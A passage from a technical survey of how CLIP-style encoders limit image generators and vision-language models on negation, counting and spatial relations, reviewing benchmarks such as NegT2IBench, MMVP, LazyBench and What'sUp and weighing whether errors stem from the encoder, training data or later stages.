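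Negation remains difficult even in short prompts. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup" on eleven generator configurations. The cup has to appear in both cases, so a generator cannot pass by leaving it out. Nine of the eleven did worse on the negated prompts. For colour, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. Across all prompts, including longer ones, the picture showed exactly what the prompt ruled out in 41.5% of the failed statements. The table gives the accuracy of six generators on prompts with a single statement.

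| Generator | Positive statement | Negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the generators in the 2023 study, does better on negated statements than FLUX.2-dev, which draws requested content more than twice as reliably. The older model may do better only by accident, since a generator that often fails to make a cup red will often satisfy "a non-red cup". Still, the result suggests that much of the progress has been in drawing what a prompt mentions, whether or not it should appear.

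In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a broader range of negated prompts, such as "a desk without a lamp". Human annotators saw the negated thing in 87.3% of pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. The three open generators in the study showed erroneous agreement in their pictures, producing nearly the same one for a prompt and its negation when the starting noise was the same. The average similarity between the two pictures, measured with CLIP's image encoder, was 0.93 to 0.96.

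Gautam and colleagues also scored how much less visible the negated thing became, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is perfect. The open generators scored at most 0.038, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09. These scores are too low in absolute terms, since people counted 6.2% of cases as complete successes and the automatic measure counted only 0.5%. The gap between the open generators and the other two remained when all of them received identical prompts.

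Whether an image generator draws the right number of objects depends mostly on how many are requested. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's image generator was right every time for one to three objects, 57.5% of the time for six and 12.5% of the time for ten. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked five open generators for 12 to 30 objects, and even the best, Qwen-Image, drew the exact number in only 21% of pictures.

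Matching an exact count is a strict test, so Yue and Vance also checked whether asking for more objects produced more. They kept the object and starting noise fixed, changed only the number requested and had people count the results. For requests of two to eight, when two pictures had different counts, the one with the larger request had more objects 80–99% of the time. For requests of 12 to 25, this fell to 78% for Qwen-Image and 73% for FLUX.2 [klein], which both use language models as text encoders, and to 57% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 47% for FLUX.1-dev. A result of 50% would mean that the number requested had no consistent effect.

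Generators also remain unreliable at spatial relations. In *NegT2IBench*, prompts without negation that placed one object in front of or behind another succeeded only 41.7% of the time on average. Many of these prompts combine objects that rarely appear together, such as a backpack and a parking meter. In *SpatialReward* (2026), GPT Image 1 scored 0.84 on GenEval but 0.37 on a harder spatial benchmark that includes orientation and three-dimensional relations, while Qwen-Image scored 0.87 on GenEval and 0.23 on the harder benchmark. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) identifies spatial reasoning as the main bottleneck in current generators.

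The newest commercial generators still fail on hard prompts. In *GenOlympiad*, a set of 801 such prompts, Google's Nano Banana Pro met every requirement in 17.1% of the tasks on quantity and precision and 11.2% of those on spatial reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 did so in 13.2% and 18.4%, respectively. These rates are a poor guide to performance on everyday requests, because Hu and colleagues chose tasks they expected to be difficult, such as drawing 23 dice that add up to 131.

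Failures with negation, larger counts and spatial relations have therefore persisted in newer generators than the ones in which Tong and colleagues found them. None of these benchmarks has separate scores for "few" against "many" or for past against future, so it's less clear how much those failures have changed.

### Encoder, training data or generator?

The best evidence that the encoder matters comes from *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025). Wang, Ge and colleagues trained 27 generators with the same architecture, images and training procedure, changing only the text encoder or how the generator used its output. GPT-4o then scored how well the pictures matched the prompts, from 0 to 1.

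| Text encoder | Layers used | Negation | Counting | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | last | 0.480 | 0.529 | 0.608 |
| T5-XXL | last | 0.599 | 0.677 | 0.741 |
| Mistral-7B | last | 0.524 | 0.576 | 0.665 |
| Mistral-7B | average of all | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.780 |
| bge-Gemma2 | last | 0.623 | 0.662 | 0.729 |
| bge-Gemma2 | average of all | 0.712 | 0.745 | 0.782 |

CLIP came last in all three columns. It is also much smaller than the others and accepts only 77 tokens. Wang and colleagues lengthened the prompts with a language model, so CLIP may have lost the end of some of them. The negation scores are less certain than the rest, because Elfatairy and colleagues found that AI judges agree less with people when a question contains a negation. Even so, such large differences would be hard to explain if the encoder played no part.

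The two Mistral-7B rows use the same language model, but averaging its layers instead of using only the last one raised the negation score from 0.524 to 0.630. The encoder evidently captured the distinction, but the last layer represented it in a form that the generator used less well.

Training data offers a second explanation. *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found negation words in only 0.70% of the captions in LAION-400M, a public collection used to train open versions of CLIP. Many of those captions don't describe anything missing from the picture, such as one for a ribs recipe that includes the words "You will NOT fail". People rarely caption photographs with what isn't there. This also affects the generator, which learns from captioned images too. Even with a perfect encoder, it would have few examples of how "without a lamp" should change a picture.

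Replacing the encoder in a finished generator has had mixed results, as one would expect if both the encoder and the rest of the generator contribute to failures. When Elfatairy and colleagues put Park's retrained encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5, overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%, though the two runs also differed in another setting. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) reports that its own retrained encoder raised the same generator's score from 32.60% to 45.65%, while a third encoder retrained for negation lowered it to 28.40%. Different tests may explain part of the disagreement, since the prompts in *TNG-CLIP* request one object without another, whereas those in *NegT2IBench* negate colours, materials and relations.

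For large numbers, the problem lies mainly after the encoder, in a generator that has not learned to use the encoded number. Yue and Vance trained a linear model to read the requested number from the CLIP vector in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The linear model put pairs of large numbers in the right order 89% of the time, including numbers it hadn't seen in training, but the generator's pictures followed the order only slightly more often than chance. The generator was able to draw large groups. When Yue and Vance started it from a noisy grid with the right number of objects, 59% of the pictures had the right count, compared with 4% from the prompt alone.

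Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues (2026), in *ORCA*, argue that the same is true of spatial relations and matching colours to objects. They left the CLIP and T5 encoders unchanged and added a training signal that ties the generator's internal state to visual features. This improved results on both kinds of prompt, although their generators were small and still scored far below current ones on GenEval. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, found that a measure computed from the text encoder can flag risky combinations before an image is generated, but that the best place to detect a problem is not necessarily the best place to correct it. Mined pairs may therefore help predict failures even where changing the encoder wouldn't remove them.

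A third possibility is that some prompts are hard for any system. *GenOlympiad* partly tests this, because it also includes language models that draw by writing code. One of these, GPT-6 Astra, met every requirement in 40.8% of the quantity tasks, more than twice the rate of the best image generator, though its pictures were less attractive. The tasks are hard, but much of the difficulty lies in how image generators draw. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the quantity score rose from 13.2% to 24.3%, but the spatial reasoning score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

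No single explanation covers all the failures. CLIP made several of them worse, which is why mining its embeddings worked so well in 2023. Newer encoders separate more captions, so searching for conflated pairs should find fewer of the remaining failures, especially those where the generator doesn't use what the encoder provides.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Tong and colleagues connect their results to algorithmic monoculture, in which many systems use similar algorithms or training data and so make the same mistakes. If two generators each fail independently on 20% of prompts, both will fail on only 4%. If they share the component that causes the failures, both may fail on the same 20%, and switching from one to the other would not help.

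A shared component is also hard to repair. Correcting CLIP's embeddings doesn't correct the generators built on it, because they were trained with the old embeddings, and most would need retraining. Tong and colleagues therefore recommend stricter testing for components that many systems are likely to reuse. Park and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining only the text encoder and keeping it compatible with CLIP's existing image embeddings, but in the mixed results above, a compatible replacement didn't always help.

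The evidence that generators fail on the same prompts is weaker than the argument suggests. In the labelling study, each pair went to only one generator, so the 80% doesn't measure overlap. The paper's figures show the same prompts failing on several systems, but its authors selected those examples. A better test would be to run the same prompts through many generators and check whether those with the same encoder fail together more often than those with different encoders. The comparison is needed because difficult prompts would produce some overlap whatever the encoder. Elfatairy and colleagues ran the same 4,800 prompts through all eleven of their configurations, so their data could support such a test.

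## CLIP-blind pairs: images that look different but embed alike

The same search works on CLIP's image encoder, which many open vision-language models use to process images. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, MultiMon co-author Shengbang Tong and a new team looked for CLIP-blind pairs, images that look clearly different but have very similar CLIP embeddings.

### From mined pairs to a benchmark

The team searched ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images chosen for their visual appeal. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.95 under CLIP and below 0.6 under DINOv2, the reference encoder. They then inspected each pair by eye to find a visible detail CLIP had missed, and wrote a question about it with two possible answers, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions,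 one for each image. A model answers the two questions of a pair separately and gets credit only if both answers are right. Guessing would give a pair accuracy of 25%.

This scoring rule is well suited to finding erroneous agreement. A model that gives the same answer for both images gets exactly one right, so it answers 50% of the questions correctly but scores 0% on pairs. Random guessing would score 25% on pairs, so a score far below that suggests that the model is repeating its answers. An appendix figure shows four models' answers to nine of the questions. The models failed on 27 of these 36 attempts, and in 26 of those failures they gave the same answer for both images. An encoder that conflated the images would explain this, but so would a model's tendency to answer "yes".

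Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, so their pair accuracy was between 91% and 96%, depending on how their errors were spread. In late 2023, the best model, GPT-4V, got 38.7% of pairs right. Google's Gemini also beat guessing, but Bard and the open models LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 did not. GPT-4V scored 40.3% when the team swapped the order of the two options and 37.3% when they relabelled them. The team took these similar scores as evidence that the fault lies in the vision encoder, but the scores only rule out sensitivity to how the options are presented.

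Current models do much better. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.0% for the open model Qwen3-VL-235B and 81.9% after additional training. It calls this "task accuracy" without specifying whether that counts pairs or single questions, while other recent work, such as *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), still counts pairs. If the 80.0% refers to questions, the model's pair accuracy is between 60% and 80%, still far above GPT-4V's and below people's. The ambiguity matters more for smaller models. With additional training, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 58% to 60%, which would be a good result for pairs but close to guessing for single questions.

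These scores also no longer test the encoder that the pairs came from. *AppCon-Bench* (2026) notes that Qwen3-VL uses an encoder based on SigLIP 2. That encoder may separate many of the pairs that CLIP conflates, and it may conflate others that are not in MMVP. Finding these new pairs would require repeating the search with the new encoder.

### Nine visual patterns

To turn the individual failures into categories, the team gave GPT-4 the questions and answer options, but not the images, and asked it what an embedding model seems to struggle with. GPT-4 listed nine patterns. Because these came from the questions, they describe differences that people had noticed and thought worth asking about. MultiMon instead gave its language model the mined captions themselves.

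The team built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, to test CLIP-type encoders on these patterns directly. They reworded some questions as short descriptions and added more where a pattern had too few. Each item has two images and two descriptions, and the encoder has to match both images to the right descriptions. Each pattern has 15 items, so the table gives scores out of 15. The last column shows the best score any of the ten encoders got on each pattern.

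| Pattern | What differs between the images | Original CLIP | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | which way something faces or moves | 2 | 4 |
| Presence of specific features | whether something is in the picture | 2 | 4 |
| State and condition | for example, whether the ground is wet | 3 | 11 |
| Quantity and count | how many things there are | 3 | 6 |
| Positional and relational context | where things are relative to each other | 2 | 5 |
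| Colour and appearance | the colour of something | 8 | 10 |
| Structural and physical characteristics | the parts or shape of an object | 3 | 7 |
| Text | words or symbols in the picture | 1 | 4 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | where the camera was | 2 | 8 |

Several patterns, including presence, number and position, resemble MultiMon's categories for captions. The results for colour also agree. The original CLIP did best on colour here, and differences in attributes such as colour had one of the lowest success rates in MultiMon, meaning that CLIP usually separated those captions.

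### Do larger encoders separate the pairs?

The ten encoders range from 428 million to 5 billion parameters and come from five families: OpenAI's CLIP, SigLIP, DFN, MetaCLIP and EVA. Their average scores ranged from 19.3% for the original CLIP to 39.3% for a DFN model with just under a billion parameters. The largest encoder, from the EVA family, scored 33.3%. Higher image resolution didn't help much either, and DFN's score fell from 39.3% to 34.8%.

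*Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that larger models and more data helped with only two patterns, colour and state. The scores better support a slightly different claim, that no encoder did well on the other seven. The best viewpoint score is six items higher than the original CLIP's, while the best colour score is only two higher. Viewpoint is missing from the paper's list because its best score, 8 out of 15, is still poor.

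With 15 items per pattern, each item is worth 6.7 percentage points. If an encoder's true success rate is 50%, its score will typically be off by about 13 points. The two OpenAI encoders in the test, which differ in image resolution, got 8 and 3 of the colour items right. The overall scores vary less, since each of the 135 items is worth only 0.74 points, but they still vary. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, trained a smaller CLIP model three times, changing only the random seed, and the three versions got 16, 20 and 24 items right.

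The test also puts the original CLIP at a disadvantage, since most of the pairs were chosen because this encoder conflates them. Another encoder could score higher without being better on images in general. The other encoders' results are more informative, because they all still failed on most of the items even though the images weren't chosen to make them fail. The weakness seems to be common among encoders that learn by matching images with captions.

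But these scores don't isolate the image encoder. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the embeddings of the two images and $v_1$ and $v_2$ those of their descriptions. To pick the right image for each description, the encoders need

$$v_1\cdot(u_1-u_2)>0\quad\text{and}\quad v_2\cdot(u_1-u_2)<0.$$

If the text encoder gives both descriptions the same embedding, these conditions contradict each other, however well the image encoder separates the images. MultiMon found that CLIP's text encoder often conflates captions that differ in spatial relations or number, so some failures on MMVP-VLM may come from the text encoder.

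### The correlation between CLIP's errors and the chatbots'

*Eyes Wide Shut?* argues that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to the models built on it. It tests this by sorting the MMVP questions into nine patterns and comparing each chatbot's scores on those patterns with CLIP's scores on the same patterns in MMVP-VLM. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP's image encoder.

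With nine data points, unrelated scores would produce a correlation beyond ±0.67 less than 5% of the time, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. However, the sample is too small to show how strong the relationship is. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.49 to 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 0.09 to 0.93 for InstructBLIP.

CLIP's nine scores are also unreliable. The two OpenAI encoders' scores correlate at only 0.21 across the nine patterns. Leaving out colour raises this to 0.64, so a single pattern can change the result substantially.

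Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that CLIP causes the chatbots' errors, because some patterns may be harder for every system. The scores of one SigLIP and one DFN encoder, both at the lower resolution, correlate at 0.89, although neither takes input from the other. Bard and Gemini, whose vision encoders were not public, correlated with CLIP at 0.79 and 0.72, about as strongly as the two open models. The paper suggests that these models share CLIP's limitations, but shared difficulty explains the correlations equally well. GPT-4V's correlation with CLIP was only 0.31.

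MMVP alone doesn't establish that CLIP's conflation causes the chatbots' failures, because it contains only pairs that CLIP conflates. A model might fail on these questions because the details are small, the scene is unusual, or its language model is biased toward a particular answer. A control set with the same kinds of questions about pairs that CLIP separates would help. If the chatbots did much better on those, conflation would be a more convincing cause. Also, LLaVA-1.5 uses patch vectors, which can retain details missing from the single image vector that the search compares.

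Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran a much larger correlation test, across encoders instead of patterns. They combined 70 vision encoders with three language models, trained all 210 combinations in the same way and averaged each one's results on 11 benchmarks. They then looked for a low-compute measurement of the encoder that would predict these averages. One candidate measures whether images with similar embeddings also have captions that the language model represents similarly.

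This measurement predicted performance poorly when it used one vector per image and ordinary similarity scores, with a rank correlation of 0.19 in one comparison and 0.42 in another. Yang and colleagues then rescaled the vectors so that a few dominant directions no longer determined the similarity, and the correlations rose to 0.78 and 0.75. Comparing patches as well raised the first to 0.85. The choice of encoder evidently affects the finished model, but the ordinary cosine similarity of whole-image vectors, which the search for CLIP-blind pairs uses, predicts that effect poorly. Two images may score 0.95 mostly because their vectors match in the dominant directions, even though the rest of the vector still distinguishes them.

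### Mixing CLIP with DINOv2

Changing the encoder and retraining the model is a more direct test of causation than a correlation. The team did this with LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5. They replaced CLIP's features with a weighted sum,

$$f=(1-w)\,f_{\text{CLIP}}+w\,f_{\text{DINOv2}},$$

and trained a separate model for each of seven values of $w$. The table gives each model's pair accuracy on MMVP and its score on a benchmark of instruction following.

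| Share of DINOv2 ($w$) | MMVP | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 0.25 | 7.9% | 79.4 |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 0.625 | 15.0% | 76.4 |
| 0.75 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 0.875 | 16.5% | 69.3 |
| 1 | 13.4% | 68.5 |

Adding DINOv2 more than tripled the MMVP score, but instruction following steadily declined. DINOv2 learned from images without text, so its features are probably harder for a language model to use.

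The results support a role for the encoder, but even 18.7% is below what random guessing would score. The search selected only pairs that DINOv2 clearly separates, yet the model that used only DINOv2 reached just 13.4%. An encoder that separates two images is evidently not enough if the rest of the model doesn't use the difference.

A comparison between LLaVA and its successor, LLaVA-1.5, supports the same conclusion. With the same image resolution and CLIP as the encoder, LLaVA scored 6.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. LLaVA-1.5 has a newer version of the language model, and its main training stage used 665,000 examples instead of 158,000. These changes raised the score more than any mixture with DINOv2 did.

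The team also tried an interleaved version that avoids most of the loss in instruction following. CLIP and DINOv2 each get their own adapter, and the language model receives the two sets of vectors alternately, in their original spatial order. In LLaVA, this raised the MMVP score from 5.5% to 16.7%, while instruction following went from 81.8 to 82.8. This design doubles the number of vectors the language model receives, but that alone doesn't explain the gain, because using higher-resolution images with CLIP, which also provides more vectors, raised the score only to 6.0%.

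In LLaVA-1.5, interleaving helped less. The MMVP score rose from 24.7% to 28.0%, a gain of five pairs out of 150. Instruction following fell from 84.7 to 82.7, and accuracy on a test of reading text in images fell from 61.3% to 55.3%, the latter partly because the interleaved model used a lower resolution.

MMVP also favours DINOv2, because the search kept only pairs that DINOv2 separates. Two other vision-only encoders, MAE and MoCo v3, had no part in the selection but still raised LLaVA-1.5's score, to 27.3% and 26.7%. The benefit therefore probably isn't just a result of the selection, but these gains amount to only three or four pairs.

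### LazyBench: models that describe what they get wrong

If an encoder has lost a detail, the model should get that detail wrong however the question is phrased. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* with LazyBench, a set of 101 images. They mined pairs from ImageNet and MMVP with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99, and judged by eye, without a reference encoder, whether the two images differed. They wrote yes/no questions about the differences and kept images on which GPT-4V had answered wrongly. For each image, they then asked about the same detail with a yes/no question, a multiple-choice question, a short-answer question and a request for a description. For example, they asked whether a motorcycle racer is wearing a long-sleeved suit, and separately asked for a description of what he is wearing on his upper body.

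The correct answer to all of these yes/no questions is "no". As a control, Zhao and colleagues also asked reversed questions, to which the correct answer is "yes". The last column shows how often a model that had failed the original yes/no question still described the detail correctly.

| Model | Answer is "no" | Answer is "yes" | Description | Described correctly after a wrong yes/no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
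| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 81.2% | 84.2% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4V | 28.7% | 64.4% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.5% | 64.4% | 76.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.7% | 57.4% | 59.3% | 62.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 34.7% | 80.2% | 48.5% | 53.0% |

The last column is close to each model's overall accuracy on descriptions, so a wrong yes/no answer is little evidence of whether the model can describe the detail. If the encoders had lost the details, the column would be close to zero. The result is most informative for LLaVA-1.5, which is known to use CLIP. In about half of its yes/no failures, CLIP's output must have contained the detail.

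Zhao and colleagues call this behaviour "laziness" and suggest that a one-word answer gives the model less opportunity to use the image. A tendency to agree with the question probably explains part of it. LLaVA-1.5 was right 80.2% of the time when the answer was "yes" but 34.7% when it was "no". Zhao and colleagues object that most of the models correctly answered "no" to questions about things unrelated to the image, which GPT-4V did 92% of the time, but an unrelated suggestion is easier to reject than a plausible one. GPT-4V's yes/no score is also low partly because the test images were chosen based on its errors.

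Agreement doesn't explain everything, however. GPT-4V averages 46.5% over the two kinds of yes/no question, no better than guessing, yet it described 69.8% of the details correctly. When Zhao and colleagues had it describe the detail before answering, its score on the original questions rose from 28.7% to 52.5%. The same mismatch occurs on questions not mined from CLIP. On 1,000 yes/no questions from VQA-v2, a standard benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-13B gave 192 wrong answers, but it could correctly describe the relevant detail in 79 of those cases.

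In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) traced two MMVP errors inside LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the same family. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into features that people can interpret, to see what CLIP's image encoder had detected. The first question was whether a cup was on a surface or a hand. The model answered "surface", although the encoder had detected gloves and the model was attending to the hand. It answered correctly after they changed "a hand" to "a hand with a mitten", though the new wording also gave it a hint. The second question was whether an elderly person with a walking frame was sitting or standing. The encoder's output included features for wheelchairs and sitting, and removing them changed the model's answer from "sitting" to "standing". The encoder therefore contributed to the second error but had supplied the right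 cue in the first. Lim and colleagues chose both examples by hand, so it remains unclear which kind of error is more common on MMVP.

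## When another model reads what CLIP's similarity score misses

Some image pairs that CLIP conflates cause little trouble for a model that uses CLIP's own image encoder. Li and colleagues showed this using What'sUp, a benchmark of photographs of the same two household objects in different arrangements, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. In the first version of their paper, in 2024, they reported that the left/right pairs had an average CLIP similarity above 0.99, while the cut-off for CLIP-blind pairs is 0.95. On one set of pairs, CLIP chose the correct caption for both images only 1.9% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 did so 93.2% of the time with the same image encoder, whose weights stayed frozen throughout LLaVA's training.

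These percentages fit a set of 103 pairs, of which CLIP got two right and LLaVA-1.5 got 96. CLIP was right on 49.0% of the individual images, so it must have chosen the same caption for both images in 97 pairs. Nearly all of its failures were therefore erroneous agreements. A search for similar embeddings would have predicted these failures, but it would have predicted the same ones for LLaVA-1.5, which chose the same caption for both images in only seven pairs.

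The scoring method doesn't explain the gap. Li and colleagues first asked LLaVA-1.5 whether each caption matched the image and compared its probabilities of answering "yes". When they asked it directly whether the object was on the left or the right, it got 98.1% of the pairs right.

### How much room a similarity of 0.99 leaves

Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are about 8 degrees apart. If both have length 1, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2-2(0.99)}\approx 0.14$. In a typical coordinate, they differ by about 14% of the coordinate's size. Storing the numbers in 16 bits introduces rounding errors of at most about 0.05%, so the difference, though small, is easily large enough for a computer to use.

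Suppose that a later stage has learned to measure embeddings along the direction $\hat d$ that separates the two images $u_1$ and $u_2$:

$$\hat d=\frac{u_1-u_2}{\lVert u_1-u_2\rVert},\qquad u_1\cdot\hat d=\frac{1-0.99}{\sqrt{0.02}}\approx 0.07,\qquad u_2\cdot\hat d\approx -0.07.$$

Multiplying these values by a weight of 100 gives about 7 and −7. A logistic function then turns these scores into a 99.9% probability of "left" for one image and 0.1% for the other. Neural networks often learn weights and directions like these.

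However, the same direction has to work for new images. Moving a mug and moving a book must shift the embedding in roughly the same way, and changes in lighting or background must not shift it much along that direction. Cosine similarity measures only the size of the difference between two embeddings, so it can't show whether a pair at 0.99 differs by a consistent signal for left and right or by something unrelated.

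High similarities are also less unusual in CLIP than they sound. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) found similarities of 0.70 to 0.90 when comparing prompts with prompts, and similarly high values for images with images. Embeddings of the same type evidently share a large common component. If unrelated images have an average similarity $c$, then removing their average vector changes a similarity $s$ to approximately

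$$s'=\frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

With $c=0.8$, removing the common component lowers a similarity of 0.95 to 0.75, but lowers 0.99 only to 0.95. The component therefore makes pairs near the usual cut-off look more alike than they are, but it can't explain LLaVA-1.5's success on pairs at 0.99.

### One vector for the image, 576 for its patches

The more important explanation is that LLaVA-1.5 doesn't use the vector that the similarity score compares. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture 336 pixels wide into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and computes a vector for each, 576 in all. It also computes a vector at an extra position, called [CLS], to summarize the whole image. The similarity score uses only the [CLS] vector, and so did the search for CLIP-blind pairs. LLaVA-1.5 receives the 576 patch vectors instead. When a mug moves across the table, the vectors for the patches it left and the patches it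 now covers can change a great deal while the [CLS] vector hardly changes.

Li and colleagues tested this by training a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the [CLS] vector. They used LoRA, which saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights, so they also trained an ordinary version with LoRA for comparison. On the same left/right pairs, the ordinary version scored 68.9% and the [CLS] version 8.7%. The table shows these results and those of their attempts to improve CLIP itself. What'sUp has two sets of photographs, A and B, and each figure is the percentage of pairs for which the model got both images right. A dash means that the paper gives no result.

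| Model | A: left/right | A: on/under | B: left/right | B: front/behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 7.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.2% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 52.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA, patch vectors | 68.9% | 52.4% | 78.4% | 72.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA, [CLS] only | 8.7% | 8.7% | 4.9% | 12.7% |
| CLIP, further training | 1.9% | – | 5.9% | – |
| CLIP, further training with hard negatives | 1.0% | – | 1.0% | – |
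| CLIP with patch vectors | 9.7% | 10.7% | 9.8% | 6.9% |
| CLIP with patch vectors and positions | 22.3% | 13.6% | 20.6% | 12.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 as an encoder, with question | 95.1% | 35.9% | 100% | 22.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 as an encoder, without question | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The [CLS] version's errors suggest that it had no useful information about left and right. It gave the same answer for both images in 73 of the 103 pairs. In the other 30, it got both images right nine times and both wrong 21 times. A later stage could in principle use the small difference between two vectors with a similarity of 0.99, but this one apparently didn't, and LLaVA-1.5's success came from the patches.

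The argument from erroneous agreement applies only when the output depends on the compared embedding alone, so this success doesn't refute it. The success also isn't strong evidence that the [CLS] vector keeps the distinction. But the [CLS] version's failure doesn't prove that the vector loses it, because that version had to learn from one vector per image instead of 576, and a different training method might have found a signal that this one missed. The 24-point drop from the original LLaVA-1.5 to the LoRA version shows how much training matters even when the input stays the same.

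### Better data or a different way of reading?

LLaVA-1.5 was also trained on different data from CLIP, so Li and colleagues trained CLIP on that data too, converted into captions. This made no difference on set A. They then added hard negatives, captions that look almost correct but mean something else, by changing phrases such as "on the left" to "on the right". The score fell to 1.0%. These runs kept the image encoder frozen, but training the image encoder as well didn't help SigLIP, a similar model, which scored at most 3.9% on set A.

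The data may not have contained enough examples. Only about 13,000 of the 665,000 conversations in LLaVA-1.5's main training set contain one of the left/right phrases that Li and colleagues searched for. They also used batches of 512 and didn't train any model from scratch, which they acknowledge limits their conclusion about data. The experiment does show that LLaVA-1.5's data wouldn't quickly repair CLIP.

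Giving CLIP's score access to the patches helped a little. Averaging the patches discards their order, so Li and colleagues also encoded each patch's position. This raised accuracy on set A to 22.3%, still worse than guessing. Replacing the text encoder with a stronger one built from a language model lowered accuracy to 10.7%.

Their most informative experiment turned LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder. They used the vector at its last position as the embedding, trained the encoder with a contrastive loss like CLIP's, and matched images to captions by cosine similarity. The encoder scored 95.1% on set A when the prompt included the question "Is the mug to the left of or to the right of the plate?", with the relevant objects filled in, and 0.0% when the prompt only asked it to represent the image.

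Cosine similarity itself therefore doesn't prevent CLIP from telling left from right. CLIP summarises an image without taking the question as input, whereas the language model can use the question to give more weight to the relevant patches before producing a single vector, so the same two photographs can have nearly equal embeddings for one purpose and clearly different ones for another.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, since Li and colleagues chose the question wordings that worked best, and most of the training had included questions. Even with the question, the score for front and behind stayed below chance. But including the question also helped on MMVP, raising the score from 9.3% to 30.0%.

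### MMVP remains harder

LLaVA-1.5's near-perfect results on left and right don't extend to the CLIP-blind pairs. On MMVP, Li and colleagues report 36.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and 14.0% for CLIP. They rewrote the questions as captions and tested whether the model matched each caption to the right image, so the scores in *Eyes Wide Shut?* aren't comparable with this 36.0%. With the original questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 25.3%, about what guessing would give.

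A model that answers "yes" for both images fails the original test, but it can still pass the matching test if "yes" is slightly more probable for the right image. The higher score therefore suggests that LLaVA-1.5 has some information about the differences that its ordinary answers don't reflect.

Two further results support this. LLaMA-3-V, which combines the same frozen encoder with a different language model, scored 50.0% on the matching version, while Phi-3-V scored 30.7%. Li and colleagues also changed how LLaVA-1.5 chooses its words, without retraining it. Their method compares the model's word probabilities with and without the image and strengthens the image's contribution. This raised the score on the original questions from 25.3% to 31.3% (from 38 pairs to 47).

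A language model doesn't always improve on CLIP's own similarity score, though. On EqBen-mini, another matching test, CLIP got 40.0% of pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 32.9%. On COCO-Counterfactuals, CLIP got 87.7% and LLaVA-1.5 got 57.9%, but that benchmark was built with CLIP embeddings, which may favour CLIP.

### Lost or unread?

A model can miss a distinction because the encoder lost it or because the next stage doesn't use it. Let $z=f(x)$ be everything the encoder passes on about an input $x$, and let $y$ be the distinction, such as left or right. The encoder has lost $y$ if no function of $z$ predicts it better than guessing, so no later stage can recover it from $z$. The distinction is unread if some function of $z$ predicts it but the next stage doesn't.

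Researchers usually use a linear probe to test whether an encoder's output contains the information needed for a task. They freeze the encoder, collect inputs with known labels and train a simple classifier that computes $w\cdot z+b$ from the encoder's output $z$. Then they test the classifier on new inputs. If it succeeds where the full model fails, the encoder's output contains the information but the full model doesn't use it.

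The probe might instead have learned the task from its own training examples. To check for this, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels in *Response Wide Shut?*. A probe that did well on those would be memorising examples, and success on the real labels would then mean little.

A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't use, or the researcher may have removed it while preparing the input, for example by averaging all the patches. High cosine similarity is also inconclusive, because two vectors can be close and still be separable.

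### What probes find inside vision-language models

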